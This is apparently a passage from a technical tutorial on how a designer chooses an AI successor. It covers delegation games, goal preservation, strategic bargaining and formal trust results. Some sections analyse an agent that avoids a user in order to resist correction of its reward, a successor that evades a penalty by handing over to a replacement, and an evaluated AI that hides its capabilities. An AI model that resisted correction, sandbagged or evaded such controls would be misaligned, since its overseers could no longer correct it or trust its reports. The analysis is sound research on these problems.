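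How much the principal loses depends on the task. An organisation that buys through a division inclined to overspend should let the division choose freely below a cap, much as the ship's designer should set a speed limit. A seller can work through an intermediary without losing revenue by tying the resale price to the wholesale price and offering to buy the goods back. But if the delegate and the agent jointly own an asset, no restriction on menus can guarantee that it goes to whoever values it more. A principal who dealt with both could guarantee this when their shares are similar.

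The agents in this model already exist and have private information, whereas the ship's successor would build its replacement and know the replacement's objective. The designer therefore faces a simpler problem, as long as it can enforce the list of permitted designs.

### Which agents preserve their goals

A successor that can rewrite its own objective is in effect choosing a replacement for itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that what it does depends on how it values the future. Let $u_t$ be its present objective and $\pi$ its present policy, let $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ be those it will have after the act it is considering, and let $\gamma$ be the weight it gives to the next period. It may assign an act any of these values:

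$$\begin{aligned}\text{hedonistic:}\quad&\mathbb{E}[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}]\\ \text{ignorant:}\quad&\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}]\\ \text{realistic:}\quad&\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}]\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent judges the future by the objective it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present objective but assumes it will keep acting as it does now. A realistic agent uses its present objective and correctly predicts how a change of objective will affect its behaviour.

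Suppose a full-objective successor can change its objective tonight to one that values every outcome at 10. The three kinds of agent compare these payoffs:

| Agent | Without the change | With the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8.2 | 10 | makes the change |
| Ignorant | 8.2 | 8.2 | indifferent, may change by accident |
| Realistic | 8.2 | between −1.8 and 8.2 | never gains |

The realistic agent's range is wide because its later self would not care whether it sailed or waited. In the worst case, it would wait in calm weather and sail in storms.

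Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. They show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. This strengthens an earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which covers an agent that changes itself only if it strictly gains by doing so.

The penalised successor is realistic in this sense, yet it hands the ship to a replacement with a different objective. The theorem does not cover this case, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's payoff does not depend on the modifications themselves. The penalty violates this assumption because the same voyage in the same storm is worth 5 to the successor if it sails with the device and 10 if a replacement sails without one. If the successor valued every voyage in a storm at 5, whoever was in charge, it would have no reason to hand over. The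 designer should therefore attach the penalty to the outcome rather than to the successor's act.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar assumption explicit with a multi-agent diagram in which an agent's later selves are separate players. If three conditions hold, an agent that anticipates how its later selves will act has no reason to influence their reward function except to preserve it. The first two are that the reward function does not directly affect the world and carries no information about the world. The last, which the fine fails, is that the reward function scores only states of the world, not the reward function in force at the time.

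Preserving a goal is useful only if the goal is right. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a robot is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the robot passes a user, who corrects the function. A robot that plans for the effects of the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. A robot that plans as if its current objective will stay the same does not avoid the user, so it is corrected and collects diamonds.

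A realistic output-only successor would resist correction in the same way. If the designer tried to fit the device after building it, the successor would predict that its later self would wait in storms. Under its present objective, that would be worth 8.8 instead of 10, so it would give up to 1.2 to keep the device off. The designer should fit the device before the successor can object.

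## Choosing a design when other agents respond to the successor

So far, only the successor has responded to its design. Other agents may also respond if they can see the design and predict what the successor will do. The successor's goals then affect the designer through other agents' actions as well as the successor's own.

### A rival that sees the design

Suppose a rival merchant sees the designer's choice tonight and then decides whether to load a ship for the same port. The rival's ship leaves only in calm weather. The rival gains 5 if its ship arrives alone, loses 5 if both ships arrive, and otherwise gets 0. For the designer and a full-objective successor, sailing in calm weather is worth 4 instead of 10 if the rival's ship also sails. The other successors value sailing as before. Tomorrow the successor will see the weather, its own design, and whether the rival has loaded.

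The diagram needs a new decision node, Loading, and a new utility node, Rival's payoff. Information edges run from Design to Loading and from Loading to Choice. Loading also has edges to Voyage and Successor's payoff, and Rival's payoff has edges from Weather, Design, Loading and Choice. The s-reachability test then shows who relies on whom:

- The designer relies on the rival and the successor, because both Loading and Choice lead to Voyage.
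- The rival relies on the successor, because the path dummy → Choice → Rival's payoff is open. It does not rely on the designer, whose choice it sees.
- The successor relies on nobody. Loading is a collider on the path dummy → Loading ← Design → Successor's payoff, but the successor also knows Design, which blocks the path.

The relevance graph still has no cycle, so backward induction works with one extra step. The order is Choice, then Loading, then Design. If the rival has loaded, a full-objective successor waits in calm weather, because waiting is worth 6 and sailing is worth 4. The output-only and penalised successors sail in calm weather whether or not the rival has loaded. The rival therefore loads against a full-objective successor, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and stays out against the other two.

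| Design | Rival's response | Value without the rival | Value with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | stays out | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| No successor, wait | loads | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Full-objective | loads | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Output-only | stays out | 1 | 1 |
| No successor, sail | stays out | 1 | 1 |

The penalised successor's advantage no longer depends on its lower cost, since even a free full-objective successor would now be worth only 5.4. The penalised successor is indifferent to the rival's ship, which keeps the rival away and so helps the designer.

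Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, uses a similar example in which a firm considers entering a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist does not fight. Once the firm has entered, fighting costs the monopolist more than giving way, so a threat to fight is not credible. The monopolist can make it credible by appointing a manager who would fight anyway. Vickers quotes Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that extortionists use thugs and sadists for the same reason.

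### Two sellers

In the standard case of strategic delegation, two sellers choose quantities at the same time, and price minus unit cost is 12 minus the total quantity. If one seller sells $q_2$, the other earns the most by selling $q_1=(12-q_2)/2$. Without successors, each therefore sells 4 and earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now one designer builds a successor that values each unit sold by $s$ more than the designer does. This bonus is part of the successor's objective and costs the designer nothing. The successor maximises $q_1(12-q_1-q_2)+sq_1$, so the two best responses are

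$$q_1=\frac{12+s-q_2}{2},\qquad q_2=\frac{12-q_1}{2}.$$

Solving them together gives $q_1=4+\tfrac23 s$ and $q_2=4-\tfrac13 s$. Price minus unit cost is also $4-\tfrac13 s$, so the designer earns

$$\left(4+\tfrac23 s\right)\left(4-\tfrac13 s\right)=16+\tfrac43 s-\tfrac29 s^2.$$

This is highest at $s=3$. The successor then sells 6 and the rival 3, and their profits are 18 and 9.

The gain comes entirely from the rival's response. If the rival kept selling 4, the successor would sell 5.5 and the designer would earn 13.75, which is less than it would earn without a bonus. A designer that modelled the rival with a fixed response table would therefore not build this successor.

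If both designers build successors, with bonuses $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first designer earns

$$\left(4+\frac{2s_1-s_2}{3}\right)\left(4-\frac{s_1+s_2}{3}\right),$$

and its best bonus is $s_1=3-s_2/4$. The same holds for the second designer, so both choose 2.4. Each successor sells 4.8, price minus unit cost falls to 2.4, and each designer earns 11.52. The designers have put themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as these profits show (first designer's listed first):

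| | Second designer: no bonus | Second designer: bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First designer: no bonus | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| First designer: bonus of 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

In a diagram of this game, the two quantity decisions depend on each other, so the modeller solves them as a group. The modeller then solves the two design decisions as a second group.

These results are a special case of the model in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), where owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, which has the same effect as a bonus per unit. The incentive to distort a manager's goals shrinks as the number of competitors grows. With ten sellers in the market above, the best bonus is about 1.07.

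The direction of the distortion depends on how the sellers compete. Suppose two sellers offer slightly different products, have no production costs, and choose prices. A seller charging $p_1$ against a competitor's $p_2$ sells $12-2p_1+p_2$ units. With no distortion, each charges 4 and earns 32. When one seller raises its price, the other raises its price too, so each designer wants a less aggressive successor. In equilibrium, the successors value each unit sold about 0.55 less than their designers do. Prices rise to about 4.36 and each designer earns about 33.3, at the buyers' expense. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) reports the same contrast between quantity and price competition. A designer therefore needs to know how its rival will respond to decide which way to distort its successor's goals.

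Other kinds of design could avoid the loss from competing in quantities. Fershtman and Judd note that each owner could order its manager to sell a fixed quantity. If one successor always sells 4, the other designer cannot influence it and does best by having its own successor sell 4 too, so both designers earn 16. But a successor with a fixed quantity cannot respond to changes in demand or costs.

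Designs that respond to each other can do better still. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that if everyone knows the contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could improve it for one player without hurting another. For the sellers, one such outcome is that each sells 3 and earns 18.

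A program could support this outcome if it can read the other successor's code. Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, discusses a simple program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects. The sellers' version would sell 3 if the other program is identical and 4 otherwise. A designer that built anything else would earn at most 16, so neither would want to switch. However, Oesterheld points out that even an extra space in one program would end the cooperation, because the two would no longer be identical.

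### When the rival cannot see the design

A design that the rival cannot see can't directly change what the rival does. Suppose the rival expects a bonus of 3 and sells 3. The designer would then leave out the bonus, because a successor without it would sell 4.5 and earn the designer 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that understands this will not expect a bonus. In equilibrium there is no bonus, and each seller sells 4 and earns 16.

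Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that such hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments that change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of delegation and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. These conditions usually do not hold. When they don't, a contract term that addresses only an ordinary problem between principal and agent may also commit the agent in its dealings with others.

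In the ship example, without the information edge from Design to Loading, the designer's best choice depends on the rival's and vice versa. In one equilibrium, the designer still builds the penalised successor and the rival stays out. The rival can expect this design without seeing it, because the penalised successor is cheaper than the full-objective one and behaves the same way if the rival stays out. In another equilibrium, the rival loads and the designer builds nothing and gets 5.4, so hiding the design makes the outcome less certain.

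If the full-objective successor were free, the penalised one would no longer deter the rival. With the rival away, the designer would prefer the full-objective successor, which would be worth 8.2 instead of 7.2. The rival would foresee this and load, and the designer would get 5.4.

Katz's negative result concerns Nash equilibrium outcomes, including those that depend on empty threats. A hidden successor can sometimes make such a threat real. Suppose the designer could also build, for free, a stubborn successor that shares its goals but always sails in calm weather, even alongside the rival's ship. If the rival stays out, this successor is worth 8.2, the same as a free full-objective one, so the designer loses nothing by building it. A rival that expects the stubborn successor stays out. But this equilibrium is fragile, because the designer would prefer the full-objective successor if there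 were any chance of the rival loading by mistake.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps even though nobody else observes it and the players could act for themselves. Whether it helps depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the delegation.

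Suppose the rival in the sellers' game sees the design with probability one half, and the successor does not know whether the rival has seen it. In equilibrium, the designer's best bonus is 1.2, the successor sells 4.8, the rival sells 3.6, and the designer earns 17.28. An even chance of observation therefore gives the designer 64 per cent of the benefit of certain observation.

### Secret revisions and partly visible commitments

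Showing the rival a design helps the designer only if the designer cannot secretly change it afterwards. The designer could show the rival a successor with a bonus of 3, wait for the rival to settle on selling 3, and then remove the bonus. A rival that knows this is possible will ignore the design it saw, and the designer's profit will return to 16.

Continued communication can also undo a commitment. *Commitments with Third Parties* studies a principal that hires an agent to deal with an opponent under a visible, irrevocable contract. It finds that the principal gains only if it can cut off communication with its agent or between the agent and the opponent. If all three can keep talking, they bargain again, and the principal does no better than it would have alone.

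Causal games represent a commitment as an intervention that fixes one agent's decision rule before the others choose theirs. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, with these payoffs (leader's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower chooses, so without commitment the follower chooses left and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader visibly commits to choosing each option half the time, it gets 3.5. If the leader commits to bottom without the follower knowing, the follower still chooses left. Mishra and colleagues state that the leader then gets 2, but according to their payoffs it gets 1.

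Their method also covers commitments that only some agents see. It puts the interventions in order and lets each agent choose its policy after the last one it can see. An intervention can thus be pre-policy for the successor and post-policy for the rival. In the sellers' game, this gives the second and third rows below:

| What the rival knows | Successor sells | Rival sells | Designer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
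| It sees a final bonus of 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| It is unaware that the designer has added a bonus of 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 |
| It is unaware that the designer has removed a bonus of 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 |
| It knows that the designer can change the bonus unseen | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The last row needs an ordinary equilibrium calculation, like the one for a successor that suspects a hidden device. A designer that counts on 20.25 assumes the rival will suspect nothing.

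### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

When several designers each have a successor, a bad result may be unrelated to a successor's goals. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the possible causes in games where several principals each have one agent that acts for them. Control problems arise between a principal and its agent, and cooperation problems arise among the agents. Either kind can come from conflicting preferences (poor alignment) or from poor decisions (limited capability).

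This gives four measures, each equal to 1 at best:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 minus half the distance between the principal's and the agent's payoff functions, after putting them on a common scale |
| Individual capability | how close the agent comes to its best response, on a scale from its worst response (0) to its best (1) |
| Collective alignment | 1 minus the average distance between each agent's payoffs and the agents' overall welfare, giving more weight to stronger preferences |
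| Collective capability | the share of the gap between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome that the agents recover by cooperating |

One can adapt the first measure to the ship by giving equal weight to the four combinations of weather and act. A full-objective successor then has an individual alignment of 1, a penalised one about 0.64 and an output-only one about 0.16. The measure does not show which successor to build, because it also counts outcomes the successor would never bring about.

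The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible average payoff. With hats marking the principals' quantities, the loss $\hat w_\star-\hat w$ is at most

$$\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i(1-IA^i)+r^*\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R.$$

The first term is the loss from individual misalignment, where $IA^i$ is individual alignment and $\hat m^i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences. In the brackets, $w_0$ is the agents' average payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium, $w_\epsilon$ is the worst average they may get if they make mistakes, $w_\star$ is their best possible average, and $CC$ is collective capability. $K$ and $r^*$ adjust for scale, and $R$ covers cases where the agents' relative strengths of preference differ from their principals'.

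For two sellers with full-objective successors that make no mistakes, only the cooperation term remains. Each successor earns 16 but could earn 18, so their collective capability is 0 and the limit is 18 − 16 = 2, which is exactly what each designer loses. The loss can be far greater in other games. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can have a unique Nash equilibrium in which the principals miss almost all of their possible gains.

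Even perfect scores for individual alignment and both kinds of capability guarantee only a Pareto optimal outcome for the principals. If one agent's payoffs are on a larger scale than its principal's, agents that maximise the sum of their payoffs may favour that principal too much.

In experiments with randomly generated games, average welfare rose with each measure. In one set of games with about ten outcomes each, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because cooperation is easy in small games. Alignment was also easier to estimate from data, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but did not.

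The theory does not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, so it can't replace the analysis of the sellers. A bonus of 3 makes the successor less aligned with its designer, but it raises that designer's profit from 16 to 18 and lowers the two sellers' average profit from 16 to 13.5. The misalignment is bad for the principals as a group, though one of them chose it deliberately.

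### Successors locked into incompatible demands

Commitments can also lead to conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes this danger in a research agenda on bargaining between AI systems. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either discovers the conflict.

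Suppose the resource is worth 100, and each designer can lock its successor into demanding 60 or 40. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight and end up with 10 each. A designer that sees the other's demand of 60 before choosing its own will settle for 40, so each wants to lock in 60 first. If neither can see the other's choice, the game has an equilibrium in which each demands 60 with probability 1/4. They then fight with probability 1/16, and each has an expected payoff of 47.5.

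The agenda points out that if one side promises to back down when both have demanded 60, the other side could exploit the promise by making a high demand.

The agenda proposes safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, both sides could keep their demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. They do not have to agree on what division would be fair.

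If a simulated war leaves each side with 30 instead of 10 and the demands stay the same, each designer's expected payoff rises from 47.5 to 48.75. But the designers anticipate the change, and less damaging conflict makes high demands more attractive. In the new equilibrium, each designer demands 60 half the time, conflict occurs one time in four, and each expects 45, less than the original 47.5.

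The agenda considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. The designers in the example can meet the first condition and still end up with 45, because both set their demands in advance, expecting a simulated war. The second condition would keep the probability of demanding 60 at 1/4. The agenda leaves open whether the second condition is necessary.

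A designer can also make a safe Pareto improvement by adding a surrogate goal to its successor's objective. Suppose a pirate may threaten to burn the ship unless the successor hands over some cargo. The designer could make the successor care slightly more about a worthless flag than about the ship. If the successor gives in to threats against the flag as often as it would have given in to threats against the ship, and the pirate would lose less by burning the flag than the ship, the pirate will threaten the flag instead. If the successor then refuses and the pirate carries out the threat, the designer loses the flag rather than the ship.

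As with the sellers' bonus, this works only if the other agent believes the successor really has the goal. The designer would gain even more from a successor that only pretended to care about the flag and never gave in, but a pirate that suspected this would go back to threatening the ship.

Agents may not want to adopt a safe Pareto improvement. They may fear that the other side will bargain harder in response, or the two sides may prefer different improvements. The agenda cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which every agent prefers to take part. The conditions include assumptions about what agents believe and an ability to verify how the others would have acted in other circumstances. An aim of the agenda is to find out whether weaker conditions would be enough.

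The agenda predicts that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that earlier decisions could rule them out. Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. A developer might also forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a conflict then left no human able to give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

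## Checking the model when the successor is hard to predict

The solution of a designer's game depends on the assumptions that both agents know which game they are playing, that the successor maximises the payoffs in its utility node, that the designer can work out which act does that, and that each agent chooses its policy independently of the other. Any of these assumptions can fail. When one does, the designer can often repair the diagram, and can calculate how likely the failure has to be before a different design becomes the best one.

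### A successor with the wrong objective

Suppose the designer orders a full-objective successor but gets an output-only one with probability $e$, and can't tell which it got. The diagram then needs a new chance node, Type, with an edge from Design. Type has an edge to Successor's payoff and an information edge to Choice, because the successor knows its own objective. It has no edge to Design, because the designer chooses before the type is settled. The successor still doesn't rely on any other agent, so backward induction works as before.

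A true full-objective successor is worth 6.2. An output-only one that cost 2 to build sails in storms and is worth 7 − 6 − 2 = −1. The order is therefore worth

$$6.2(1-e)-e=6.2-7.2e.$$

This falls below the 5.4 from building nothing when $e$ is above 1/9 (about 0.11). The comparison matters when the penalised successor is unavailable, or when the designer also has doubts about the penalty.

Tests can reduce the doubt if the two types behave differently in them. Both types sail in calm weather, but in a storm the full-objective type waits and the output-only type sails. Even with storm tests, it takes many trials to establish that errors are rare. If one in nine supposed full-objective successors were really output-only, the probability that 26 separately built ones would all wait in a storm would be (8/9)²⁶, or just under 5 per cent.

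Inspecting the finished successor is more useful. If the designer can discover its type and leave the ship in harbour when the type is wrong, then after an error the designer loses only the 2 already spent and the chance of a profitable voyage. The order is then worth $6.2-2.8e$, which is better than building nothing when $e$ is below about 0.29.

### A penalty that the successor ignores

A penalised successor may disregard the fine. If it does so with probability $e$, the design is worth $7.2-4.2e$, as found earlier. A reliable full-objective successor is better than this design when $e$ is above about 0.24, and so is building nothing when $e$ is above about 0.43.

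The designer may doubt both designs. With the same probability of failure for each, the values are:

| Probability of failure | Full-objective | Penalised | No successor, wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.48 | 6.78 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 4.04 | 5.94 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

The penalised successor does better in every row because the device limits storm damage even when the fine has no effect. A designer that thinks its full-objective successors have a 10 per cent chance of being output-only should accept up to a 41 per cent chance that the fine fails.

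Raising the fine helps with only some kinds of failure. As with the hidden device, a successor waits in storms only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that it would have to pay the usual fine of 5. A fine of 20 lowers that threshold to 20 per cent. But if the successor gives the fine no weight, raising it will not change what the successor does.

### Agents that have different games in mind

A successor that mistakes a real device for a dummy is playing a different game from its designer. Ordinary MAIDs cannot represent this, because they assume that every agent knows the diagram and its numbers, knows that the others know them, and so on. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption.

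The example is an AI system under evaluation. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human is testing for honesty and can see the true capabilities. The human gets 1 for deploying a system that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that lied, and 0 for not deploying.

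The system, however, believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities in which the human sees only the report, gains 1 by deploying a weak system and loses 5 by deploying a strong one. It also believes that the human shares this view, so it always reports low capabilities and expects the human to deploy it every time.

In fact, the human deploys the system only when the report is true. A highly capable system therefore hides its abilities and stays unused. With these numbers, the system gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human gets 0.9, although honest reports would have given each of them 1. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game, so an analyst who solved only one game would not predict it.

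An incomplete-information MAID is a set of subjective MAIDs, one of which is the true one. Each subjective MAID contains an ordinary MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the members of the set. The only restriction is that agents know their own beliefs. Because the beliefs refer back to the same set, two members are enough for the example, even though it involves beliefs about beliefs without end:

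$$\begin{aligned}S^H&=(M^H;\ \text{human certain of }S^H,\ \text{system certain of }S^A)\\ S^A&=(M^A;\ \text{human certain of }S^A,\ \text{system certain of }S^A)\end{aligned}$$

Here $M^H$ is the honesty test, $M^A$ is the capability test, and $S^H$ is the true member.

Most work on games with incomplete information follows Harsanyi in assuming a common prior, a single distribution that each agent updates on its private information to form its beliefs. The evaluation example rules out a common prior. The system gives $S^H$ probability 0 in both members of the set, so any prior consistent with its beliefs must give probability 0 to the truth.

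Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their models are equivalent to game trees with incomplete information, and that a Nash equilibrium exists if the set is finite, each variable has finitely many values, and no agent forgets what it has done or observed. But they consider this equilibrium a poor prediction. The human is certain of $S^H$, so the human's policy for the capability test doesn't affect the human's expected payoff, and in equilibrium the human may deploy at random in that test. The system thinks the test is real and has no reason to expect a rational human to act at random in it.

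Their alternative works upwards through a finite stack of beliefs. At the lowest level, one agent takes the others' policies as fixed and finds its best response. That response becomes a fixed policy on the next level up, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the real game. In the example, the system thinks the human expects a truthful report. Such a human would deploy if and only if the system reported low capabilities, so the system always does. The human foresees this and deploys only if the report is true.

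For the ship as defined, the stack can be very short because the successor relies on nobody, so only its beliefs about its own payoffs matter. If it thinks the device is a dummy, it sails in storms, and the designer gets 3 instead of 7.2.

With the hidden device, the answer depends on the number of levels and the policies at the bottom level, both of which the modeller must supply. The best responses cycle as described earlier, so the designer expects 3 at some levels and 8.2 at others, and adding levels never leads to the equilibrium in which both agents randomise. A designer that misjudges the successor's level could get as little as 1.

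There is also no single graph for the whole structure, so the s-reachability test applies to each subjective MAID but not to the links between them. An older formalism, presented by Gal and Pfeffer (2008) in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, includes those links. It represents each agent's mental model as a node in a network, and one mental model can use others. *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games*, another paper on these networks, describes two uses that apply to the ship, covering cases where an agent has a wrong model of how the world works and cases where the modeller is unsure which model the agent has. The designer could assign the successor a model with a working device, with probability $1-e$, and another with a dummy, with probability $e$. Solving both again gives $7.2-4.2e$.

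Gal and Pfeffer's definition of equilibrium also separates an agent's best strategy from what the agent actually does. This would suit a successor that knows it should wait in storms but sometimes sails out of habit. Gal and Pfeffer report that their networks did better than other programs in tests where a program had to model opponents without knowing their strategies in advance. But according to Foxabbott and colleagues, the networks assume a common prior, which the evaluation example cannot have.

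### A successor that reasons better than its designer

Predicting the ship's successor took six easy comparisons. But a designer may want a successor because it navigates better than the designer does, and then the designer cannot work out which course it will steer.

Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for trusting such an agent on good grounds. The designer has reason to believe that the successor will apply its intelligence to the designer's goals, but cannot predict exactly what it will do. People trust their own future selves in this way. Someone visiting a new city may plan the drive without planning every step, and leave the rest to their later self.

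Standard decision theory leaves out this difficulty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. A logically omniscient designer that knew its successor would act rationally would also know the successor's policy. Solving a MAID involves the same assumption. The probabilities and payoffs determine the successor's best acts, and the method assumes that the designer can find them.

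A decision node can still express something weaker, namely that the successor will choose well by the utility in its utility node. For a full-objective successor, this is enough for a guarantee. Let $A$ be the policies the designer has thought of, $B$ the larger set that the successor can find, and $u$ the payoff they share. Then

$$\max_{\pi\in B}\mathbb{E}[u\mid\pi]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in A}\mathbb{E}[u\mid\pi].$$

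If the successor discovers a sheltered passage that is safe in storms, the designer gets at least 6.2 after building costs, even if the designer did not know about the passage.

The same inequality holds for a penalised successor, but for the successor's payoff rather than the designer's. The successor will get at least 8.8, perhaps by finding a way to put to sea without paying the fine. Handing the ship to an unpenalised replacement was one such way and left the designer with 0. So the further the successor's abilities exceed the designer's, the stronger the case for accepting the full-objective design's extra cost of 1, provided the designer is confident that it has built one.

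The guarantee is only a lower limit. Backward induction cannot turn it into an exact value or account for acts that are missing from the diagram. If two designs are each guaranteed "at least 6", the designer still has to estimate how much better than 6 each will do.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent can rely on such an estimate. In the paper, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the act they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. The paper presents its results as sketches.

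In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Trust in its later self is then easy to prove. If only behaviour affects the outcome, the agent gains nothing by modifying its later self, because the original policy could have included the same behaviour. But this agent has already decided everything its later self will do, so it never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee.

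The other version chooses one act at a time. The agent knows that its decision rule will produce its later acts, but not which acts those will be. Demski and colleagues prove that it has no reason to modify itself if several assumptions hold, including that each modification changes only one of its responses. They are most troubled by the assumption that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as the best option available. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

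A ship's designer needs an estimate of the same kind, though not a perfect one. It can build a full-objective successor without knowing what the successor will do, as long as it knows the result will be worth more than 5.4. If it underestimates that value by more than 0.8, it will wrongly keep the ship in harbour. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal working note, argues that such errors carry over to the trust result without growing. An agent that undervalues its future choice by some amount may prefer a modification by at most that amount.

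Demski and colleagues would like to base the estimate on a theory of agents that have not finished their calculations. They start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, and the group has so far offered only conjectures about how to overcome this.

### Proving that a successor is safe

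A cautious designer may require proof, rather than an estimate, that an action is safe before taking it. Suppose it builds a successor with the same rule and axioms. Handing over the ship then seems easy to justify, because the successor will sail only after proving that sailing is safe.

The designer has difficulty inferring that sailing is safe from the fact that the successor can prove it. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves $A$, then $A$ is true" only when it can prove $A$. The designer therefore cannot accept the successor's proofs in general, even though it would have accepted each one if it had found it first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. A designer with stronger axioms could trust the proofs of a successor with weaker ones, but then each generation could prove less than the one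 before.

Trusting successors without grounds also causes a problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. An agent with such trust puts off a task forever because it can always do the task later. For example, a ship might never leave harbour if each of its successors could hand over to another.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* explores the middle ground with a toy model. A program X is offered chocolate, and it also has to decide whether to accept another program, Y, as its successor. X loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses, and so on. A winner never loses. X can find out whether any statement is provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If X always accepts the chocolate, its fate depends on how it picks successors:

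| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| never | X wins but has no successor |
| Y has the same code as X | X wins but rejects even trivial changes |
| Y is provably a winner | X wins but rejects a copy of itself |
| "if X is a winner, so is Y" is provable | X accepts losers |
| Y provably cannot lose in fewer steps than X | X wins, and accepts itself and all provable winners |

The last rule works one step at a time. X cannot lose in one step, because it takes the chocolate. Any successor it accepts also cannot lose in one step, so X cannot lose in two steps, and so on. The argument assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. If we replace accepting chocolate with waiting in storms, this rule stops a successor from handing the ship to an output-only replacement, which would lose in one step. But the rule covers only properties that an agent either has or lacks, so the designer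 could not use it to determine whether a design is worth 6.2 or 7.2.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with an assistant that only proves theorems. The designer could treat "sailing is provably safe" as permission to sail, which lets it rely on the assistant without checking the proof line by line. This approach fails in other cases, such as when the designer knows that for every day there is a proof that the hull will hold on that day, but has no single proof that it will hold on all of them.

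Weaver's solution adds assertible statements, which are statements for which a perfect justification exists. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but not that they are all true. Knowing that a statement is assertible permits any action that the statement itself would permit. This covers the hull, because a general statement is assertible whenever every instance of it is. To avoid contradictions, the system does not infer $A$ from "$A$ is assertible", and it does not assume that either $A$ or its negation must hold when $A$ is about assertibility.

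A successor that acts is harder to approve than an assistant, because the designer has to endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. A designer can avoid this by letting the second agent think but not act, but the ship's designer cannot, since it has to settle everything tonight. Weaver also constructs an endless sequence of acting agents, each with a slightly stricter standard of proof than the one before. The standards are counted down from a number that has no definite value, so the countdown never ends. Weaver admits that this construction is nonstandard and thinks it unlikely that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

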